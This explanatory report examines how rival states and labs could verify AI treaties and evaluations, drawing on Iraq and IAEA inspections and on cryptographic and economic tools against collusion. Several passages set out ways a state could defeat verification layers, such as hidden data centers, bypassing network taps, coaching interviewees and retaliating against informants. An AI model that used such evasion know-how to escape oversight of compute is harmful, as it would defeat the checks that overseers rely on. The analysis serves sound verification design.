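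After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by its successor UNMOVIC, reports that governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors. Some governments also supplied equipment.

In 1996 American technicians installed a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a Washington Post report that the technicians hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The spying was unrelated to UNSCOM's mission, and UNSCOM reportedly didn't know about it. The US government had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept radio messages from Iraq's security services. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House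 spokesman says everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

If the report is right, one government could steal Iraq's secrets using only the staff and equipment it had lent to the inspectorate, without help from the inspectorate's head. An AI inspectorate that borrowed its computers or cameras from one state would expose a rival's model to the same kind of theft.

The spying damaged confidentiality more than correctness. UNMOVIC credits the inspectors with destroying large numbers of chemical weapons and finding enough evidence to make Iraq reveal parts of its biological program. But the scandal made it harder to resume inspections, which had stopped in December 1998 after a long dispute with Iraq. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and RFE/RL reported that France wanted a system that did not rely on officials lent by governments. Inspectors did not return until late 2002,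 and UNMOVIC found that Iraq had worked on banned missiles in the meantime.

UNMOVIC hired its staff on UN contracts. According to the Arms Control Association, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, promised that intelligence would flow only "one way", from governments to inspectors. That makes it harder for a government to use an inspectorate openly as a source, but a UN contract can't stop inspectors from secretly reporting to their own governments. Inspectors still depend on governments for intelligence, which may be selective or wrong.

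### How the IAEA chooses its inspectors

The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, employs its own inspectors and forbids them to take instructions from any government. The agency proposes inspectors for each country. The country can reject individuals but can't choose its own inspectors. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's board takes up the matter. The country can have its officials accompany the inspectors, as long as the officials don't delay them.

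A veto over inspectors protects the host from suspected spies, but the host can also use it to exclude the best inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors working there. An AI inspectorate might have even more trouble replacing barred inspectors. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI. Many of those best able to spot a hidden training run will have worked for labs in one of the rival states, and the other state may refuse to admit them.

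The IAEA does not run spies, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They advise against giving an international agency its own power to spy, because that would expose states to a new threat. But an agency without spies gets many of its leads from states that have their own interests.

### Equipment that both sides can check

Two states do not need a neutral inspector if each can check the equipment for itself. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without opening the missile.

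The United Kingdom and Norway began working on a more difficult problem in 2007. An inspector may want to know whether a sealed container holds material from a nuclear warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The two countries' 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed description, shows a green or red light and deletes the data.

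A light is easy to fake, so the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged the device. The host has to be sure that the device isn't secretly recording the measurement. The two countries therefore designed it together from ordinary electronic parts. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module, then take the old one away and examine it. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module, one of them rigged. If the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine away to examine, there is a 90% chance that the rigged copy is among those nine.

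In a 2009 exercise, Norway and Britain swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power, and British inspectors followed a mock weapon, containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, as the Norwegians took it apart. The Norwegians supplied the seals for the containers, but the inspectors added glitter in glue and photographed its random pattern so that nobody could replace the seals unnoticed.

The device worked each time, but the exercise exposed weaknesses. The hosts supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the inspectors did not check it for tampering during the exercise. At times there were too few hosts to watch the inspectors, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The two teams grew friendlier during the work, which helps cooperation but can make inspectors less critical.

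None of the measurements could prove that the object was a real weapon, which specialists call the initialization problem. The same problem arises in AI testing when a lab presents a model and claims it is the one its customers use, because the test results can be accurate even if that claim is false.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes a later exercise in which the British hosts kept so much secret that the Norwegian inspectors left the site unsure how its work fitted into the dismantling process. The paper still calls the device a research tool. The two countries are NATO allies, so the project provides little evidence about how rivals would behave. Even cooperative partners can argue about who may check the equipment. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an account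 of a host team that wanted to take part in the checks. The monitors found this intrusive and refused, which made the hosts doubt the monitors' sincerity.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips, and call them largely independent. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps that record traffic between them, and analog sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

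Each of these layers has to answer four questions:

- Did the lab do the work that it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the lab use its known data centers for anything else?
- Does it have hidden data centers?

A complete layer could answer all four questions on its own, so the other layers would provide backup. A state that wants to cheat will look for the question on which it is least likely to be caught.

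Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If all six are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. But if the taps and sensors always fail together, and so do the three layers that depend on people, only three layers are independent. The chance that all six miss the violation is then 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

One state could interfere with every layer, though not equally easily.

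| Layer | What the state could do | What it would find hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Order a domestic chip maker to add a flaw, or attack chips in its data centers | Chips designed and made abroad |
| Network taps | Run a cable around them | Foreign inspectors at the site |
| Analog sensors | Supply power through a hidden line | Foreign inspectors at the site |
| Whistleblowers | Choose loyal staff and threaten their families | People who leave the country |
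| Interviews | Coach the staff | Contradictions among many accounts |
| Foreign intelligence | Use secrecy and decoys | Satellites and spies run by a rival |

A hidden data center could defeat all three technical layers at once, because it would have no taps or sensors and the state could equip it with older chips that lack the required security features. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips designed to block forbidden work would help only after someone had found the factories and perhaps the older chips, probably with the help of people and satellite images. They also propose tracking chips from the factory onward, but chips already in use would be difficult to trace. In the example, if only the three layers that depend on people remain and they can only fail together, the chance of missing the violation is 50%.

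The technologies can therefore fairly be called "largely independent", but their vulnerabilities to a determined state are correlated. Intelligence gathering by a rival is the most independent layer, because the state under inspection can't give orders to the rival's agencies. But third states have to trust the rival to report what it finds.

### People who might talk

A secret project becomes riskier as more people learn about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not including everyone who built or maintained the data centers. The table shows the chance that at least one person reveals a secret project if each decides independently.

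| People who know | If each has a 0.5% chance of talking | If each has a 0.1% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | 39% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% |

A state can therefore keep a project secret much more easily if the group is small and loyal. AI could shrink the group further by doing more of the research, although people would still have to build the data center and lead the project. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. To keep the project secret, a few people would have to remove or omit this training, and one of them might reveal the project.

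Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues propose letting them read some declarations in confidence and meet the verifier's staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for the state to cut off their contact with the verifier. Scher suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, but money is less useful to people who can't leave the country.

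The case of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, shows how valuable and dangerous talking can be. After Kamel fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq released a large collection of documents and admitted much more about its biological weapons. He returned the next year after being promised a pardon and was killed within days.

Interviews can catch people even when none of them wants to reveal anything, because it is hard for a large group to tell the same false story in detail. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could frighten the interviewee into silence. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, UN inspectors had the right to private interviews, but many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, apparently to prove to their government that they had said nothing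 wrong.

Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organization is not doing forbidden research. If all the signers know what the organization is doing, one honest signer is enough to prevent a false statement. But a government could threaten all of them, or the employer could choose signers who don't know about the forbidden research.

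### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart expect much of the technology for verifying AI treaties to take years to develop, but argue that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors could visit data centers now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This would show where the chips are, but not what they are being used for.

Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing large training runs by dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group would have fast connections inside it but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would mainly need to check the cables and would not have to read any code.

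*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a last resort for states that trust none of the monitoring methods. These states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it.

| What inspectors check | What a corrupt inspector could leak | What the host has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are off | Almost nothing about the models | All use of those chips |
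| Each group has only a slow outside connection | The layout of the data center | Large training runs |
| The chips have not moved | The number and location of the chips | Freedom to move chips |
| Repeating some of the work gives the same results | Weights, data and code | Little or no AI work |

A state that worries most about theft may accept stricter limits in return for less intrusive inspections. In every case, a corrupt inspector could still help the host by overlooking a violation. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. Rivals would then have to rely on intelligence agencies to find out what was inside, or accept that the treaty did not cover those sites.

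Checking a lab's work by repeating it requires a data center that all parties trust not to leak secrets. If the rivals put it in a neutral country, neither rival's police could seize the computers, but the host country's intelligence service might secretly help one side, as Switzerland's did in the Crypto AG case. A treaty could keep local officials out of the building, much as diplomatic law keeps them out of embassies. A promise from the host country's ministers would not be enough, since Swiss intelligence hid what it knew about Crypto AG from successive defense ministers for more than 25 years.

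### What states have agreed so far

As of December 2026, no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to examine AI data centers. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on AI risks but set up no way to check on each other. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, again without a way to verify it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature that year, requires members to report on how they carry it out, but it does not provide for international inspections or cover national defense. The White House Accord is an agreement between the US government and American companies, so it gives other states no right to inspect.

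Arms control also offers less to build on than it once did. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but none had taken place since 2020.

If a crisis led states to agree on AI inspections, they would probably want them quickly. UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months, with staff borrowed from governments. An AI inspectorate could also borrow experts from governments and labs, but it would then depend on the organizations it was supposed to check. To avoid this, states would have to start hiring and training independent inspectors before they had a treaty.

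## Ways to deter, detect or survive collusion

A verifier that can't find parties it trusts to act separately can still make collusion riskier or limit the damage it does. Cryptographers and economists have developed several tools for this. Each replaces the non-collusion assumption with a weaker one, such as that colluders want to keep a deposit or don't trust each other.

### Opening every copy but one

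A covert adversary cheats only if it is unlikely to get caught. Aumann and Lindell give two parties, such as a lab and an evaluator, a fixed chance of catching each other cheating. One party turns the computation into a scrambled circuit, which the other can run without seeing the secrets inside. A dishonest builder could scramble a different computation, so it has to build several circuits, say ten. The other party picks nine at random to open and check, and then both use the tenth. A builder that rigs one circuit has a 1 in 10 chance of success, because that circuit must be the one left closed.

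The builder could also rig the step that feeds in the other party's data, so that the run fails for some inputs and the failure reveals them. To prevent this, the protocol splits every input bit into m random parts. With ℓ circuits, the chance of catching a cheat is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Three circuits and three parts give 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and ten of each give about 9/10. The computation takes only a constant factor longer than one that protects against semi-honest adversaries.

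*From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) did the same for protocols with an honest majority. Its method catches cheating with probability 1/4 and roughly doubles the resources a protocol needs. At that detection rate, deterring a cheat requires a potential loss of three times the potential gain, compared with one ninth of the gain when the detection probability ε is 9/10. Most systems that run AI models on hidden data have no protection against a server that returns false values, so doubling the resources they use could be worthwhile.

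Under the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, a cheater that gets caught learns nothing, but under a weaker one it may still learn the other side's secrets. A state that wants a rival's weights might accept the embarrassment of being caught, so a scheme that protects weights needs to meet the strongest definition.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

An honest party may know that the other side cheated without being able to prove it. In a dispute between a lab and an evaluator, each could accuse the other, and the public would have to guess which one had cheated. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this problem has kept covert protocols out of many practical settings. To address it, Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi proposed protocols in 2012 that let the honest party produce a certificate of cheating that anyone can check.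 The certificate reveals nothing about honest parties' private data, according to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023).

Even if every message is signed, a cheat can avoid exposure by no longer replying once it learns which copies the other side will open. In *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin solve this with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver gets the items it chooses but the sender does not learn which. Each party uses it to obtain the random numbers used in some of the other's copies. Both then run all the copies and sign the record without knowing which copies the other can check. If Bob's messages do not match his random numbers, Alice can publish the signed record, and anyone can repeat Bob's calculation.

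This works best for steps that involve no secret inputs, such as making the random triples that two servers use for multiplication. For these steps, the certificates add almost no overhead. At least one copy has to stay unopened by both sides, so each side checks fewer than half of the copies, and the chance of catching a single rigged copy is below one half.

A certificate carries no penalty by itself. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) studies how to add payments that make honesty more profitable. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) ties one party's input to an earlier commitment, which could stop a lab from swapping its weights before a test. However, this can halve the guaranteed chance of catching the other party cheating.

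Exact replay could supply similar evidence outside MPC. If a lab signs each log entry and an exact recomputation gives a different result, the signed entry is evidence against the lab for anyone allowed to see the inputs. Cankaya treats rival states under an AI treaty as covert adversaries.

None of these measures help when all the parties to a computation collude, because no honest party is left to check. They also don't help when servers only compare their shares afterwards.

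### Shares that identify their seller

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a buyer who advertises online for shares of someone's secret, offering each server a large reward and immunity. Their scheme lets the owner trace a sold share to the server that sold it.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem developed the idea in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). In their model, corrupt servers sell a program that contains their shares and returns the secret when someone enters the missing shares. An investigator can enter shares and study the results, but can't look inside the program.

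The earlier example of a weight of 42 shows how this can work. Servers A, B and C hold shares of 59, 76 and 93, and any two are enough to recover the weight. The investigator enters A's share, 59, and the program returns 42. The investigator then enters 60 instead to find out whether B or C sold its share. The program returns 44 if it contains B's share, because the line through 60 and 76 starts at 44, and 92 if it contains C's.

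Real programs can be harder to trace. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the guarantees of all earlier schemes, and it presents stronger schemes. These, like the schemes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025), also work when some groups of a given size may open the secret and others of the same size may not. Two rival states would need this flexibility if every group that opens the secret had to include both of them.

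Tracing could deter a single server from selling its share of a model. But if enough servers collude to rebuild the weights, they can sell a plain copy, which looks the same whoever sold it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe a similar problem with shared decryption keys in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*: the holders can together sell a working key that identifies none of them. The paper's scheme makes such keys traceable, but holders of a key to encrypted weights could decrypt the weights and sell those instead. Tracing also wouldn't deter a state that steals a model for its own use, because it has no reason to sell anything.

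### Giving colluders proof against each other

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to deter a group large enough to open a shared secret from opening it too early. Everyone who holds a share pays a deposit. If a group opens the secret too early, at least one member can prove it to a judge, such as a program on a blockchain, and the judge confiscates another member's deposit.

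Signing the shares would not achieve this, since a holder could remove the signature before passing its share on. The colluders could also run their own MPC on their shares to output only the secret, so that none of them saw another's share.

Dziembowski and colleagues therefore require a huge number of hashes to open the secret. One computer can compute them quickly, but they assume that MPC would be far too slow. So the colluders have to let one member do the hashing, and that member can use its record of what it hashed as proof against the others. Even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire, they can't fabricate proof against a holder that kept its share to itself. A newer design by Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) also protects against colluders who get help from a trusted third party.

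This method suits secrets that the holders will eventually open, such as test questions. An evaluator could divide its questions among five institutions, which would open them only after the lab had committed to its weights. The evaluator could still leak the questions, because it wrote them. The method does not suit weights that servers have to use under MPC, because it is meant to make MPC on the secret impractical. It also fails if one adversary, such as a government or the leader of a bloc, controls enough shares, because that adversary has no partner who could betray it.

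*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, makes no assumption about how colluders communicate. The first holder to prove that it knows the secret gets a reward, and all the others pay a penalty, so a holder that expects to lose this race does better not to collude. But innocent holders can also be penalized. Suppose any three of seven holders can open the secret, and two malicious holders recruit a third, who reports first. The other six then pay, including four who did not collude.

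To avoid this, Gong and colleagues restrict which groups can open the secret. With seven holders, they allow only seven groups of three, chosen so that any two holders belong to exactly one group together. Two reports therefore point to the third colluder, and innocent holders aren't penalized. But this scheme deters collusion only if no holder is malicious, whereas the simpler version tolerates one. Three absent holders can also block a legitimate opening, while it takes five if any three holders can open the secret.

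### Paying workers to betray each other

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong and colleagues use contracts to stop two cloud companies from giving a client the same false answer. Suppose a regulator hires two workers to re-run a lab's test. Each pays a $400,000 deposit and receives $120,000 for a job that costs it $100,000. If their answers differ, a third party repeats the work for $250,000. A worker that lied loses its deposit, which covers the third party's fee, and the remaining $150,000 goes to the honest worker.

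| What one worker does | Its profit if the other is honest | Its profit if the other sends the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| Sends the agreed false answer | −$400,000 | $120,000 |

Being honest pays more in both columns. This is true whenever the deposit is larger than the cost of the job plus the third party's fee, here $350,000.

The workers would both earn more by lying together, but neither can trust the other to go through with it. They can solve this with a secret contract of their own. One worker, the ringleader, offers the other a bribe of $50,000, and each deposits $600,000 in the contract. A worker that breaks the deal forfeits its deposit to its partner.

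Dong and colleagues respond by offering immunity to the first worker that reports the deal. This worker signs the secret contract and sends the false answer as promised, but also gives the client the correct one. The client then calls in the third party, takes both deposits and compensates the informant.

| What happens after both sign the secret contract | Ringleader's profit | Other worker's profit |
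|---|---|---|
| Both lie and nobody reports it | $70,000 | $170,000 |
| The other worker answers honestly | $200,000 | −$430,000 |
| Both lie, but the other worker has reported the deal | −$450,000 | $220,000 |

Once the ringleader has signed, its partner earns the most by reporting the deal, so a rational ringleader never proposes one. A worker that reports an invented deal loses $250,000.

The contracts require a task with a single correct answer, and exact replay makes this possible for many AI computations. They could work well with refereed delegation. The informant's correct answer would give the referee two results to compare, so the referee could find the first false step without repeating the whole job. A cheaper referee would allow a smaller deposit. The contracts don't protect confidentiality, because both workers still see the weights.

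Dong and colleagues also assume that no outsider pays the workers to lie. A lab that would gain $50 million from a false score could offer each worker $25 million if both lied successfully. Under the first contract, the deposit would then have to exceed $25.35 million to keep honesty more profitable, and few small auditors could afford that much.

### When colluders can punish an informant

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that colluders can study a reporting scheme before they write their own rules. They can each deposit money in a secret contract that destroys the deposits if anyone reports them.

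If the ringleader's contract destroyed both workers' $600,000 whenever the client called in the third party, an informant would lose $430,000 instead of gaining $220,000. It would do better to keep quiet and earn $170,000.

Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reporting scheme can withstand unlimited retaliation, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder. But a scheme can make retaliation expensive. If t colluders are needed and the scheme takes a deposit D from each, their design withstands secret contracts that hold a retaliation deposit of up to about (t − 1)D per colluder. With five colluders and scheme deposits of $1 million, each colluder would have to risk about $4 million in the secret contract. With two colluders, each would have to risk only about $1 million, the same as the scheme's own deposit.

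Kelkar and colleagues find that services that run continuously are better protected. The servers can leave their deposits in place for years as a normal business expense, but a customer who wants a secret favor would have to leave money in the retaliation contract for just as long, which could cost more than the favor is worth.

Retaliation doesn't require a formal contract, though. A lab that spends billions of dollars a year with a cloud company could threaten not to renew, and the company would probably fear that more than losing any deposit an evaluator could ask for. Between states, the threat might concern trade or military protection.

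### Removing the chance to signal

In 2004 Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague studied rational secret sharing, in which selfish people who each hold a share of a secret are supposed to reconstruct it together. Each wants to learn the secret but would rather the others did not. If everyone has to send a share at the same moment, a holder who stays silent never does worse and may learn the secret alone, so they all stay silent. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known last round solves this. Three or more holders can solve it if nobody can predict the last round.

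In a simplified version of the solution, each round's shares reveal the real secret with probability β and a worthless decoy otherwise. Nobody can tell which until all the shares are out, and if anyone stays silent, the others stop for good. Suppose the secret is worth 1 to a holder if everyone learns it and 3 if only that holder does. Staying silent is then worth 3β on average and cooperating is worth 1, so holders cooperate if β is less than 1/3.

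This could help several states open a test result that they all want to see, but it would not help with a lab that expects a bad score and hopes nobody learns it. Kelkar and colleagues also note that research on rational participants usually ignores collusion. If any two of three holders can open the secret, two of them can open it privately without the third.

Most cryptographic protocols ask participants to choose random numbers, and cheats can hide messages to each other in their choices. In a collusion-free protocol, participants fix their random choices at the start, which leaves them no freedom to send signals later. In 2005, Matt Lepinski, Silvio Micali and abhi shelat proved that such protocols exist for every finite task in which all actions are public, provided that participants can use sealed envelopes as well as cryptography.

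Their result does not cover messages sent outside the protocol. Two cloud companies can defeat it with a phone call, so it is little use between companies. It is more useful for computers in a building where guards can block other channels. The Secure Gateway Device applies the same idea when both sides choose its random numbers by a joint coin flip. Exact replay applies it by removing a lab's freedom to vary a model's answers.

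### Drawing a committee at random

An adversary that doesn't know who will carry out a check has to bribe many candidates in advance. If 6 of 20 candidates are corrupt and a fair draw picks the committee, each seat has a 30% chance of going to a corrupt candidate.

| Committee size | At least one corrupt member | Corrupt majority | All members corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 20.2% | 1.8% |
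| 5 | 87% | 13.1% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 99% | 3.8% | 0% |

For the committee of five, there are 15,504 possible draws. Of these, 2,036 contain at least three corrupt members, and only six contain five.

Judging by these figures, committees work best on tasks that need only one honest member, such as exposing a false result that anyone can verify. A committee that decides by majority vote is much weaker, especially if it is drawn repeatedly. If a new committee of five is drawn for each of 20 tests, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a corrupt majority, but a less than 1% chance that at least one is entirely corrupt. Committees are worst at keeping secrets that any member can read, since most committees include someone corrupt.

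The draw also has to happen late, because an adversary that learns the result a month early can concentrate its bribes on five people. In some protocols, members learn privately that they have been chosen and send only one message each, so their work is done before anyone else can identify them.

Some roles in AI verification may have fewer than 20 candidates. Few organizations own enough chips to re-run a frontier model, but many could hold a key share or help generate random numbers.

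### Servers with a common weakness

These calculations assume that every candidate is equally likely to serve on the committee and that the number of corrupt candidates is known. In practice, one event can corrupt several parties at once. Three servers may use the same chip, run the same faulty software or have operators who take orders from the same government.

Suppose each of three servers independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least two are corrupt is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If there is also a 5% chance that a common cause corrupts all three, the chance of losing the honest majority rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or 7.7%.

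| | Independent servers | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers: majority corrupt | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Three servers: all corrupt | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Seven servers: majority corrupt | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The common cause affects schemes that need just one honest server most, making them about 50 times as likely to fail. Adding servers doesn't help much. Going from three to seven cuts the independent risk of a corrupt majority by about nine tenths, but the total risk by less than a third. Removing the common cause, for example by replacing one server with another that has a different owner, chip maker and government, would reduce the total risk more than adding four servers of the same kind.

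Part of the increase arises because the common cause raises each server's total chance of being corrupt to 14.5%. Three independent servers with that chance would lose their honest majority 5.7% of the time, not far below the 7.7% with the common cause. But all three would be corrupt only 0.3% of the time, compared with 5.1% with the common cause. An evaluator that knows only how reliable each server is could therefore estimate the risk of losing the majority fairly well but badly underestimate the risk that all three are corrupt.

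### Making a cheat corrupt different kinds of party

Mechanisms with different weaknesses are less likely to fail from a common cause. Suppose a lab tests its own model in an enclave on another company's chips. It commits to the weights before a public draw produces the questions, and a checker chosen by a rival state later replays a random sample of the answers. To pass off a false score, the lab would have to get the chip maker's help or break the chip, and also corrupt the checker or have the sample miss the false answers. The chip maker's staff and the checker have different employers and answer to different governments, so a single bribe or order is unlikely to influence both.

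If two safeguards each have an independent 10% chance of failing, an attacker who must defeat both has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who needs to defeat only one has a 19% chance. The replay makes it harder for a lab to forge a score, because the lab has to get past a second check. But it also gives a thief a second place to steal the weights from, unless the checker works inside a guarded cluster or another protected system.

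Some combinations also protect secrets. Three servers can run a model under MPC with the weights split so that any two shares can rebuild them. If each server keeps its share in a different maker's enclave, a thief has to break two enclaves to get the weights. But MPC is so slow for large models that this combination is practical only for small ones or very short tests.

Each added party can also delay or block the result. If every party must take part and each has a 5% chance of refusing or breaking down, four parties fail to produce a result 19% of the time, and eight fail 34% of the time. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* reduces this problem with a method for continuing after a server cheats. The method's resource-intensive recovery step runs only if someone misbehaves, but the method uses a third party, which adds another non-collusion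 assumption.

A regulator could instead treat a missing result as a failed test whenever the lab caused the delay. The lab would then gain nothing by blocking a bad score. Applying the rule to every interruption would be dangerous, because a rival company or state that ran one of the servers could make the lab fail by switching that server off.
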